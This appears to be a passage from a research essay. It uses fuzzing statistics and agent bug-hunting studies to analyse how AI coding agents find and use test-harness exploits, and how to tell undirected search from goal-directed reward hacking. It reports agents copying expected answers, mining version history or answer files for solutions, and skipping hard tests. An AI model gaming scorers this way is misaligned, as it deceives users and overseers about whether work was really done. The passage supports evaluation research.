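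Another formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds as f1²/(2 × f2), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. If all kinds were equally likely and each turned up λ times on average, the numbers seen zero times, once and twice would be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Putting the last two terms into the formula gives 1, which is the term for kinds seen zero times. When some kinds are much rarer than others, the formula tends to miss the rarest, so in theory it gives a lower limit on the number unseen.

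Suppose an evaluator reads the logs of 200 runs and finds 12 kinds of exploit. Five kinds occurred once, three occurred twice and four occurred more often.

- The chance that the next run shows a new kind is 5/200, or 2.5%, so the evaluator should expect to wait about 40 runs.
- The estimated number of unseen kinds is 5²/(2 × 3), or about four, for a total of about 16.
- A related formula that Böhme gives for extrapolation predicts about three new kinds in another 200 runs.

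These formulas need only a few counts, and the evaluator doesn't have to know how any exploit works. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a separate kind. If the evaluator treats two of the exploits seen once as the same kind, f1 falls to 3, f2 rises to 4, and the estimate drops to about one unseen kind. If the evaluator splits one of the kinds seen twice into two kinds seen once each, the estimate rises to about 12. Drawing the line between kinds of exploit often takes judgement, as the overlap between Wang and colleagues' classes of flaw shows.

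Fuzzing provides much larger samples. Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, and treated each path through the program as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Inputs needed for the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

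AFL's display was misleading about this progress. At 12 hours, when new paths were still fairly common, it showed 18 minutes since the last one. At 24 hours, when they were much rarer, it showed 31 seconds. For the same reason, an evaluator who hasn't seen a new exploit for 50 runs can't conclude much from the gap alone.

Data from the rest of the week provide a rough check on the estimates. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths, and the 24-hour figures imply about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The first estimate was probably about 18% too high, and the second was certainly too low, even though it was based on more than 100 million inputs. Estimates based on a few hundred agent runs are unlikely to be more accurate.

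### Where the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume that each kind keeps the same probability. Coverage-guided fuzzing breaks this assumption by design, because each saved input makes similar inputs more likely. Fuzzing researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias. Ten minutes into a test on libjpeg-turbo, Böhme forecast that statement coverage (the share of the program's statements that have run) would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) analyses this bias and proposes estimators that allow for the growing chance of finding a particular error.

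Reinforcement learning breaks the same assumption, possibly with the opposite effect. As one successful exploit comes to dominate a model's responses, fewer of the others appear, so f1 can fall towards zero. An evaluator could then underestimate how many exploits remain to be found. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a dominant exploit, another took hold almost as quickly. The estimates are therefore better suited to separate runs of a model with fixed weights, and they describe only that model in that test harness.

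They can also fail when agents share what they find. If one agent discovers an exploit and passes it to 30 others through a common notes file, the log will contain 31 uses of one kind of exploit, although only one agent searched for it. Without the notes, some of the other 30 might have found exploits that no other agent did. Sharing therefore tends to lower f1 and make the search look more complete than it is. The same applies to a single agent that keeps its memory between tasks, like the Wordle players in Roth and colleagues' experiment, who kept using the answer file once they had found it.

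An evaluator can partly correct for this by treating each group of communicating agents as one sample. In principle, the choice of groups shouldn't change the estimated total. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether it does, for example by comparing results from 15-minute and 60-minute blocks of fuzzing. The paper cites earlier work on a related testing method in which the choice of groups did change the estimates, which is a reason to distrust those estimates.

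The simple form of Good-Turing also has a problem when one run contains several exploits, because it counts new kinds rather than the runs that contain them. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program. After 99 runs, four pieces of code have run exactly once. The hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program, and that count jumps to 1,021. The formula then gives 1,021/100, or about 10, but a probability can't exceed 1.

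Their solution is to count the runs that contain at least one kind seen in no other run. The imaginary program has three such runs, so the estimate is 3/100. In tests on eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. In the invented agent example, if all five exploits seen once came from the same two runs, the estimated chance that the next run shows something new would be 2/200, or 1%, instead of 2.5%. This matters for agents because an agent whose exploit fails often tries another in the same run.

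Even for fuzzers, researchers disagree about how reliable estimates of unseen kinds are. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations found the estimates too low on the whole, possibly because of adaptive bias. But *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes existing estimators as inaccurate and unstable, with estimates that are often too high.

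The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody knows the total coverage a fuzzer could reach in a large program. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a general method for finding this total would amount to solving software verification. Fuzzing for longer doesn't settle the question either, because almost no real program in earlier studies had clearly stopped yielding new coverage after seven days.

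One proposed rule is to trust the estimate only once f1 has fallen to the level of f2. Attanayake and colleagues set out to test this rule on real programs and on artificial ones whose total is known. The libjpeg-turbo campaign did not meet this condition after a day (f1 was 95 and f2 was 42), and the invented agent example does not meet it either (f1 is 5 and f2 is 3). With similar figures, an estimate of "about four unseen kinds" suggests that more kinds exist, but the number itself is unreliable.

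### The rising cost of new discoveries

More computing power makes it much easier to find the same bugs again than to find new ones. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested two fuzzers on almost 300 programs. On one set of programs with known vulnerabilities, a single machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to find vulnerabilities that 512 machines would find in less than a minute. But each doubling of the machines added only about the same small number of new discoveries. If one more bug requires twice as many machines, ten more require about a thousand times as many.

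Each doubling of a fuzzer's tries finds about the same number of new bugs because bugs differ enormously in how likely the fuzzer is to hit them. In a simulation, Böhme and Falk spread 1,000 kinds of bug over a range in which the rarest were about four billion (2^32) times less likely than the most common. This range spans 32 halvings, so each doubling of the tries brings about 31 new kinds within reach. The pattern disappears if all kinds are equally likely, because they then come within reach at about the same time. It also doesn't apply to a single remaining bug, because doubling the tries roughly doubles the chance of finding it while that chance is small.

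Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by compressing the time in recordings of long campaigns, which assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly. When they ran 32 fuzzers that shared nothing, these did little better at reaching new code than 32 fuzzers without any coverage feedback. New discoveries probably take more machine time than the law suggests when machines don't share inputs.

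Cornelius Aschermann, one of RedQueen's developers, responded to the paper by noting that a bug's difficulty also depends on the search method, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the computing power needed to find it by orders of magnitude. For instance, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format reaches more code with a fraction of the computing power.

### What a discovery curve for agents could show

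If agents find exploits by undirected search, and the exploits vary in probability as widely as bugs do, each doubling of the runs should reveal roughly the same number of new kinds. In the invented example, another 200 runs would add about three kinds, the next three would take 400 runs, and the three after that 800. The Chao1 estimate instead implies that the curve will level off at about 16 kinds. With only 200 runs, both predictions fit the data equally well.

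If agents mostly recall known tricks, the curve of distinct exploits against runs should rise quickly, then flatten once they have used every trick they know that the harness allows. But a model may recall some tricks far less readily than others. New exploits would then keep appearing over many runs, and the curve would look much like that of an undirected search.

If agents choose exploits strategically, the curve might hardly rise, because an agent that finds an easy way to the score has no reason to look for a harder one. Thousands of runs might show only one or two kinds of exploit. A more capable model might then quickly find exploits that a weaker one had missed, but so might a model that has read more about testing, or one whose ordinary code happens to trigger the flaw more often, as a fuzzer with better mutations would.

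A curve that rises steeply and then levels off would be evidence against undirected search over widely varying exploits, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was recalling exploits or following a strategy. A steadily rising curve could come from either undirected search or patchy recall.

Cheating rates such as Gray Swan's can't supply this curve, because a model that uses one exploit in 40 runs gets the same rate as a model that uses 40 different exploits once each. The closest measurement among the studies described so far is Ray's query count, which shows how soon a search finds its first exploit. It doesn't count the kinds found later, and the candidates came from templates instead of an agent. Ludwig and colleagues' logs cover 900 runs per model under each set of conditions, which would be enough for a first curve. Their four categories are too broad for this, because any large set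 of runs would soon contain all four, so somebody would have to sort the successful shortcuts into finer kinds and count the new ones run by run.

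## What agents and fuzzers find in the same programs

Security teams now ask agents to look for bugs in programs that fuzzers have tested for years, which makes the two kinds of search easier to compare. The agent's goal is clear because its user told it to find bugs, and teams can use a crash detector to check its findings by the same standard as a fuzzer's.

### Bugs in heavily fuzzed projects

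In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Fuzzers had already run for millions of CPU hours on some of these projects. The team gave the model a virtual machine with the projects' code, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them. The team focused on memory errors because a crash or a sanitizer can confirm them.

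One of the three bugs the report describes was in GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude tried fuzzing and then manual analysis, but neither found anything significant. It then read the project's commit history and noticed a past change related to security. It looked for other places that used the same function, found one that still had the problem, and wrote a file that crashed the program.

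In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, fuzzing and manual analysis failed again. Claude then searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse, and found code that joined several strings in a buffer that could be too small. Existing fuzzers had rarely run that line because an input has to meet many conditions to reach it.

Fuzzing failed in these runs, which isn't surprising because a little more fuzzing rarely finds anything new in programs that have been fuzzed for years. Claude's response is more informative, because it switched methods, whereas a fuzzer that finds nothing keeps mutating inputs. But human auditors commonly use both of the methods Claude switched to, so it may have been following a routine from its training data.

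The third bug was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. Its code was safe only if compressed data was never larger than the original. GIF's compression method keeps a table of patterns it has seen, and when the table is full it adds a reset marker to the output. These markers can make the output larger than the original, so that it overruns the memory set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could run every line of CGIF and take every branch without triggering the bug, because it requires a particular sequence of operations. Branch coverage fails here for much the same reason as in the maze game, where it doesn't record how far the player has got.

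Anthropic chose these three examples to show the advantages of language models over other tools, so they are weak evidence of how often agents work this way. The bugs are real, and in a post on an Openwall mailing list, Joe (2026) found what appear to be the fixes for all three in the projects' public code.

Agents have found many more bugs since then. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*.

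These totals don't show that agents are better than fuzzers at finding the kinds of bugs fuzzers look for. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many of the bugs Mythos Preview found were easy ones in code that nobody had searched before. It adds that fuzzing reaches only a small part of many critical projects because it takes a lot of work to set up. A project can therefore be fuzzed for years while the faulty part is hardly fuzzed at all, as happened with the line in OpenSC.

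### A line that had run five million times

This objection does not apply to a bug that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the bug.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the bug in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder. H.264 divides each video frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to, and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, but the counter that numbers them has no upper limit. If a frame contains 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. The decoder then treats positions outside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a change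 in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, though not a critical one.

Coverage feedback would hardly have helped a fuzzer like AFL find this bug. AFL's branch counts only go up to 255, so it treats an input with 300 slices as no more promising than one with 200, and nothing guides it from there to 65,536. An annotation that rewarded higher slice numbers, as in IJON, might have guided it, but someone would have had to suspect the counter before adding one.

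Mythos Preview also searched for such bugs over many runs. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. To keep the agents from all finding the same bug, they started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated. A typical agent read the code, guessed at a vulnerability, and ran the program to check. Another agent reviewed the reports and discarded the unimportant ones.

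The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides a 27-year-old bug. To trigger that bug, a network packet has to contain a number that passes two checks, one for being below a limit and one for being above a higher limit. A number can pass both only because the subtraction used in the comparison overflows when the numbers are about two billion apart. An agent that works this out has reasoned about the code, but the run that found the bug was one of a thousand. That run cost less than $50, a figure that Carlini and colleagues say makes sense only in hindsight.

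The same team compared models by running each one once on about 7,000 entry points into projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which neither of the others did. A fuzzing team usually needs many more tries to find more bugs, but here a better model found more with the same number of runs.

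### Reaching a chosen branch with and without feedback

In Anthropic's tests, the agents could run the program at any time, so the results don't show how much came from reading the code and how much from trial and error. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *SWE-Test*.

The benchmark has 60 tasks, taken from AFL++ runs on 16 real C and C++ programs. When an AFL++ input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, that branch became a possible task. An agent received the source code, but not the AFL++ input, and had to write an input that takes the branch.

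In one version of the test, the agent gets no information about how its inputs perform. In the other, it can submit them to a checker that returns a score. An input scores 2 if it takes the branch and 1 if it only reaches the function that contains the branch. Otherwise its score is a fraction that depends on how much of the path to the function it followed. The table shows the pass rates of seven models, all running in Claude Code.

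| Model | Passed without feedback | Passed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| Mean | 19.3% | 36.4% |

Each model had one attempt per task, so small differences may be due to chance, but the large ones are still informative. Qwen3.8-Max solved 30 tasks from the code alone, and feedback added only three more. GLM-5.1 solved one task without feedback and 14 with it. GLM-5.1 evidently needed feedback to correct its inputs, while Qwen3.8-Max could often write a working input without it.

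A pass requires the input to reach the right function and then meet the condition for the branch. Feedback raised the share of attempts that reached the function from 62.6% to 75.2%. Among those that did, the share that also took the branch rose from 30.8% to 48.4%. Feedback helped more with the branch condition, since that improvement alone would have given a pass rate of about 30% (0.626 × 0.484), compared with about 23% (0.752 × 0.308) if only the share reaching the function had improved.

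The agents needed few tries. In its developer's own scaffold, Kimi-K2.6 used the checker a median of four times per task and passed 16.7% of the tasks. In another scaffold, it used the checker 25.5 times and passed only 3.7%. A fuzzer needs about 1,000 tries to find a four-byte value, even with feedback on every byte. In the logs that Shi and colleagues could read, successful agents used each score to revise a particular assumption about the input. This extracts far more information from each result than a fuzzer does by keeping or discarding a mutant.

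More reasoning also seemed to help. GLM-5.1 passed 18.3% of the tasks without feedback at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 6.7% at its lowest setting, although it did worst at the medium setting.

The benchmark doesn't show whether agents or fuzzers are better at reaching a specific target. The researchers chose the targets from branches AFL++ had already reached while searching for any new branch. A fairer comparison would give a directed fuzzer such as AFLGo the same targets and time limit.

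### Starting where a fuzzer has slowed down

In a more open-ended test, Shi and colleagues fuzzed 11 programs for 72 hours each, by which time new coverage had become rare. They then gave agents the resulting corpus and a tool that lists the branches no input has reached. The agents had 12 hours per program to cover more code and look for bugs. The last column gives the share of the remaining code the agents reached, averaged over four coverage measures.

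| Model | Confirmed bugs | Remaining code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 7 | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5 | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4 | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 25.0% |

The models found 13 different bugs in six programs, counting bugs found by more than one model only once. All five models covered a good deal of code that the fuzzer had missed. But the researchers report no comparison with another 12 hours of fuzzing, and some of the newly covered code may have been easy to reach, for example if it handles a kind of file missing from the fuzzer's corpus.

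In four of the six programs, only one of the five models found any bugs, and six of the 13 bugs were in those programs. Because so many bugs were found by only one model, the logic of the Good-Turing estimator suggests that a sixth model would probably find new ones.

Which method does better also depends on the program. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) gave a language-model tool and OSS-Fuzz three hours each on the same libraries. The language-model tool covered more code in most of them, including libraries whose inputs follow a strict syntax. OSS-Fuzz did better on the database SQLite and the image library libpng. Both contain a lot of code for handling malformed input, which random mutation easily produces.

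### Past bugs as seeds

Park and Yun built AFuzz, a bug-finding system that is structured like a fuzzer but uses agents to search. Its seeds are reports of past bugs. One agent works out what caused a past bug, another looks for places in the code where the same mistake could occur, and a third tries to write a program that triggers each suspected bug. A fourth agent checks the result.

One of the bugs AFuzz found was the V8 bug described earlier, in which a count doesn't fit into 16 bits. A past bug in Maglev, one of V8's compilers, led AFuzz to the same mistake in another, Turboshaft, where the code looks quite different. JavaScript triggered the old bug, but the new one required WebAssembly, another language that browsers run. A fuzzer that mutated the old test program would have been very unlikely to produce one that triggered the new bug.

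Over about a month, AFuzz worked through roughly 750 past bugs and reported 40 bugs in V8, three of them duplicates. Park and Yun also ran Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, for 72 hours, and it found no bugs. The comparison favours AFuzz because V8's developers already use Fuzzilli and have presumably fixed most of the bugs it finds easily.

Agents that start from similar past bugs tend to produce the same hypotheses, so AFuzz records each hypothesis with its location in the code. If a new hypothesis concerns lines close to an earlier one, a small language model checks whether the two are the same, and AFuzz skips the repeats. This record serves roughly the same purpose as coverage in a fuzzer, but it tracks hypotheses instead of branches.

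Starting from past bugs also makes the agents less likely to repeat ideas. With a budget of about $1,000 at each of three reasoning levels, AFuzz found nine bugs in total when it started from past bugs and two when it did not. It rejected 1% to 8% of its hypotheses as repeats with past bugs, compared with 19% to 27% without them. The bug counts are small, but the difference in repetition is clear.

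Agents also often looked at only the most recent entries in the commit history to save space, so they missed older changes that might have mattered. Park and Yun shuffled the entries to address this.

Even when agents started from the right past bug, they often missed the new one. Park and Yun repeated the search five times for each of 21 bugs that their agents had found. The best set-up found 15 of them again at least once, but succeeded in only 32 of the 105 runs. An agent may find a bug by a clear chain of reasoning and still miss it in most attempts, so a single transcript can make the search look more dependable than it is.

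### Assumptions for a fuzzer to break

An agent can also read code and wrongly decide that it is safe. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. An image's colour profile states how many channels each pixel has (an RGB pixel has three). The library checks that two colour models match, which normally means they have the same number of channels. But a wildcard value passes this check without comparison. The library may then expect one channel when the profile declares 13, and much later read past the end of a small block of memory.

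An agent reading the check can easily conclude that the channel counts must agree. A fuzzer doesn't make that assumption, but it also doesn't keep an input just because the counts differ. To cause a crash, it has to produce a nearly valid profile with mismatched counts that reaches the faulty read.

In Code-Augur, an agent that considers code safe must state why in an assertion in the program. Here the assertion would be that the two channel counts are equal. A fuzzer then tries to violate the assertion, and for simple numerical assertions it gets feedback on how close each input comes to doing so. If the fuzzer succeeds, the agent decides whether the program is faulty or the assertion was too strict. Luo and colleagues use a fuzzer because a second language model would tend to overlook the same cases as the first.

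Code-Augur was tested with two models on two sets of programs with known flaws. The table shows how it found the bugs, including previously unknown ones.

| How Code-Augur found the bug | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the code | 54 | 47 |
| The fuzzer broke an agent's assertion | 45 | 30 |
| The fuzzer caused an ordinary crash | 18 | 23 |
| Total | 117 | 100 |

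With Claude, the fuzzer exposed more than a third of the bugs by breaking an assertion that the agent had treated as true. Neither the agent nor the fuzzer would have found these bugs in quite the same way alone, though the table doesn't show that either would have missed them.

Luo and colleagues also ran Claude Code alone and Atlantis, a mainly fuzzing-based system that won a US government competition for automated bug-finding. Of 39 known flaws from that competition, Code-Augur found 33, Claude Code 32 and Atlantis 25, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Code-Augur's lead was larger on new bugs, where it found 26, Claude Code 12 and Atlantis 11. But Code-Augur cost nearly three times as much per audit as Claude Code, which may explain part of its lead. Claude Code also found the one known Little CMS flaw that Code-Augur found, so an agent doesn't always need a fuzzer to find a bug of this kind.

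Outside these tests, Code-Augur found 22 new vulnerabilities in seven projects. One was in gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, where a length check printed a warning about a malformed packet but let the packet through. Several others were logic flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a network filter that some addresses could bypass. The researchers had to confirm those by hand.

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a blog post from Imperial College London, notes that an agent that misunderstands a component will write that misunderstanding into its assertions. A fuzzer can expose an assertion that is too strict, but a program can satisfy an assertion that allows dangerous behavior and still be unsafe.

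Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a system in which agents write inputs that get close to risky code. A fuzzer then mutates those inputs and passes promising ones back to the agents. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) also combines agents with coverage-guided fuzzing, and found 36 of 40 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark. The paper argues that agents alone face an endless number of places to look, so its agents first mark suspicious points in the code.

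### Auditor or pipeline

In the February report, Carlini and colleagues compared Claude to a human researcher who looks at past fixes, recognizes risky patterns, and understands some code well enough to know which input will break it. Sean Heelan had taken a similar view in 2025 in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, where he considered language models "far more similar to a human code auditor" than to fuzzing or other automated methods.

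Heelan based this on experiments with OpenAI's o3, which read code from the Linux kernel but had no tools and couldn't run anything. He asked it to look for use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory it has already freed. Given about 3,300 lines of code, it found a bug he already knew about in 8 of 100 runs. Given about 12,000 lines, it found that bug in only one of 100 runs, but in another run it found a similar bug that was new to him. Finding the new bug required understanding how two connections to the same server could interfere with each other. He estimated that o3 produced about one useful report for every 50 that weren't.

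Heelan's comparison with a human describes only the good reports. The whole search involved running the same model 100 times and having a person sort through the output. Finding the known bug would take 12 or 13 runs on average if the true chance of success was about 8% per run, and about 100 if it was 1%.

In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, security researcher Mathias Payer describes a pipeline of agents that combines existing techniques. One agent reads the code file by file and lists possible bugs, much like a static analyser, which examines code without running it. Another works out how an input could reach each suspected bug. Payer compares this to a crude form of symbolic execution, a method that calculates which inputs lead down a given path through the code. A third varies the input until the program crashes, as a fuzzer does, and a fourth turns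 the crash into a working attack.

Payer and Heelan are partly describing different set-ups. In Payer's, people have divided the work into stages, while Heelan's model only read code, so he couldn't have seen any fuzzing. *SWE-Test* gives Payer's division some support, because reaching a function and meeting the condition inside it were separate sources of failure. But the runs on GhostScript and OpenSC don't fit a fixed pipeline, since nobody had told Claude which methods to try or when to give one up. Park and Yun also found that a single agent with no fixed stages did almost as well as their four-stage pipeline, finding eight of the same 100 past bugs to the pipeline's nine.

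The difference between one run and the whole search seems more important for the comparison with fuzzers. Within a run, the agent chooses where to look and which inputs to try based on what it has read. Across runs, people start hundreds of agents, spread them over different files, remove duplicate findings and keep those that a crash detector confirms. The search across runs works much like a fuzzer's, although agents put far more reasoning into each candidate.

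Models also rely partly on recall in these searches. A model can't have memorized a bug that nobody knew about, as Carlini and colleagues argued in April, but it may have memorized the idea behind the bug. AFuzz works because the same mistake turns up in different code, and a model trained on many bug reports has presumably seen most common mistakes.

### From requested bugs to unrequested exploits

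These studies show that current agents have the skills to find many harness exploits. A scorer is usually a much smaller program than V8 or FFmpeg, so an agent that can find a wrong assumption in a video decoder can probably find one in a script that reads test results. BenchJack did this when its users asked it to.

An ordinary coding run is harder in some ways, because the agent often can't read the scorer's code and has no crash detector to show whether an idea has worked. In the closest comparison, the *SWE-Test* results without feedback, Qwen3.8-Max still satisfied half of the hidden checks, but it had the source code and knew which branch to reach. An agent that has to guess how its work will be scored would probably do worse, unless it already knows how such tests usually work.

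Like BenchJack's audits, these results don't show whether an agent would look for a flaw in the scorer when its user has asked for something else. A model's ability to find exploits doesn't always match its inclination to use them, as in EleutherAI's two fine-tuned models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, though it is one of the most capable models available.

Claude read GhostScript's commit history to find where an earlier fix had been incomplete, which is good auditing. The agents that Ludwig and colleagues studied also searched the version history, but for the answer to the task they were supposed to solve. Both searches use the same commands, so you couldn't tell from a log of commands alone why the agent ran them.

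## What would make an exploit goal-directed, and how to test it

Whether agents find exploits by broad search or by strategy is two separate questions: how varied an agent's tries are, and whether the agent picks them for their expected effect. AFLGo aims at a single place in a program but mutates its seeds blindly. Anthropic's agents searched OpenBSD very broadly, yet a typical run began with a guess about a particular piece of code. An agent that always copies the expected answers from the nearest test file hardly searches at all, but that doesn't show it copies them to raise its score.

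Counting different attempts therefore measures only breadth. To find out whether an agent uses an exploit for its effect, an evaluator has to change that effect and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### How much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it on a scale between random behaviour and the best the model could do:

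GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R_agent is the agent's average performance, R_random is the average for random actions, and R_full is the average the agent would reach if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its capabilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random. A weak model that does its best can therefore score higher than a strong model that makes little effort.

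In one of their tasks, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but each measurement of a block's height contains random error. Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Towers built from random pairs average 16 cm. The researchers separately test how accurately the agent measures single blocks and calculate from this that its towers should average, say, 17.5 cm. If they actually average 16.9 cm, the agent's goal-directedness is (16.9 − 16) / (17.5 − 16) = 0.6.

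Most of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once before moving on.

One can apply the formula to exploits by treating the exploit rate as the performance. In EleutherAI's experiment, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases unprompted and 35% when asked to, which gives a score of about 0.7 if random output almost never contains an exploit. Qwen 3 32B also reached 35% when asked but stayed below 5% otherwise, so its score is below 0.15. These scores are rough because asking a model to use exploits may not show its full ability to do so.

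A model that copied test answers automatically whenever it could would score 1, so a high score does not show that the model chose the exploit for its effect. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar problem with one of their other metrics, the number of measurements a model takes, because a model stuck in a loop looks persistent. They also test only the goal stated in the prompt, whereas a harness exploit usually serves some other goal.

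### Evidence from inside the model

An agent that pursues its goal sensibly may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing an agent's actions with its internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a grid with walls to reach a goal square. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to reconstruct its map of the grid. The probes identified around 70% of the squares correctly.

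On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many of the agent's errors could be sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. Some would fit the map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often right on an open grid. In dense mazes, only 37.4% of the wrong moves were right on the reconstructed map.

The researchers also placed a key in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key. After they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A file of test answers might similarly attract a coding agent because such files are often useful, even if the agent hasn't worked out what this one does.

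Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once. The probes therefore show that this activity contains information about the map, but how the model uses that information to choose a move is still unclear.

### Which goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path through the maze fits all three goals. An agent that exploits a scorer may likewise be pursuing a passing test, a high score, the user's approval or an early finish.

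In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in, whichever way it moves. Every action leads to the same result, so an observer can't infer the mouse's goal from its behaviour. An evaluator would have the same problem with a verifier that accepts every answer.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about language models, since Arghal and colleagues probed a model's activity while it worked and did recover useful information. But it shows that two systems can pursue the same goal with very different internals.

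One reply follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system will do. On this view, an evaluator doesn't have to find the goal inside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as one tool among others, if researchers state their assumptions clearly.

Suppose an agent exploits a scorer in 60% of runs and then learns that the score no longer matters. If the exploit is a fixed habit, the rate should stay at 60%, but if the agent wants the score, the rate should fall, say to 20%. If 5 of the next 20 runs contain the exploit, that result is about 135 times as probable at a rate of 20% as at 60%, which is strong evidence against a fixed habit. The result doesn't show whether the agent wanted the score itself or the approval that came with it. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs a case where they lead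 to different actions, such as when the user would rather receive an honest failure than a false pass.

### Three hypotheses

An agent's exploit could come from undirected search, from recall of stock exploits, or from goal-directed planning. With recall, the agent reuses a familiar trick in a familiar situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how its work will be scored. With planning, the agent predicts how an action will affect the outcome it wants and acts on that prediction.

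The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for a model whose weights stay fixed. As before, p is the chance that one blind try succeeds.

| Observation | Undirected search | Recall of stock exploits | Goal-directed planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tries before an exploit works | Many if p is small, about 1/p on average | Few if a known trick fits, otherwise no success | Few, especially if the agent can inspect the scorer |
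| Order of the tries | Arbitrary, and a failure doesn't affect the next try | A familiar sequence, much the same in every harness | Each try depends on what the earlier ones revealed |
| A developer repairs the flaw | Tries continue as before until one hits another flaw | The agent repeats the trick or moves on to another familiar one | The agent looks for the cause, then finds another route or does the task |
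| The exploit still works, but the score loses its value | No change | No change | The agent stops using the exploit |
| The test harness is unfamiliar | Success depends only on how probable the new exploit is | Tricks fail unless the harness resembles a known one | The agent studies the harness and may construct a new exploit |
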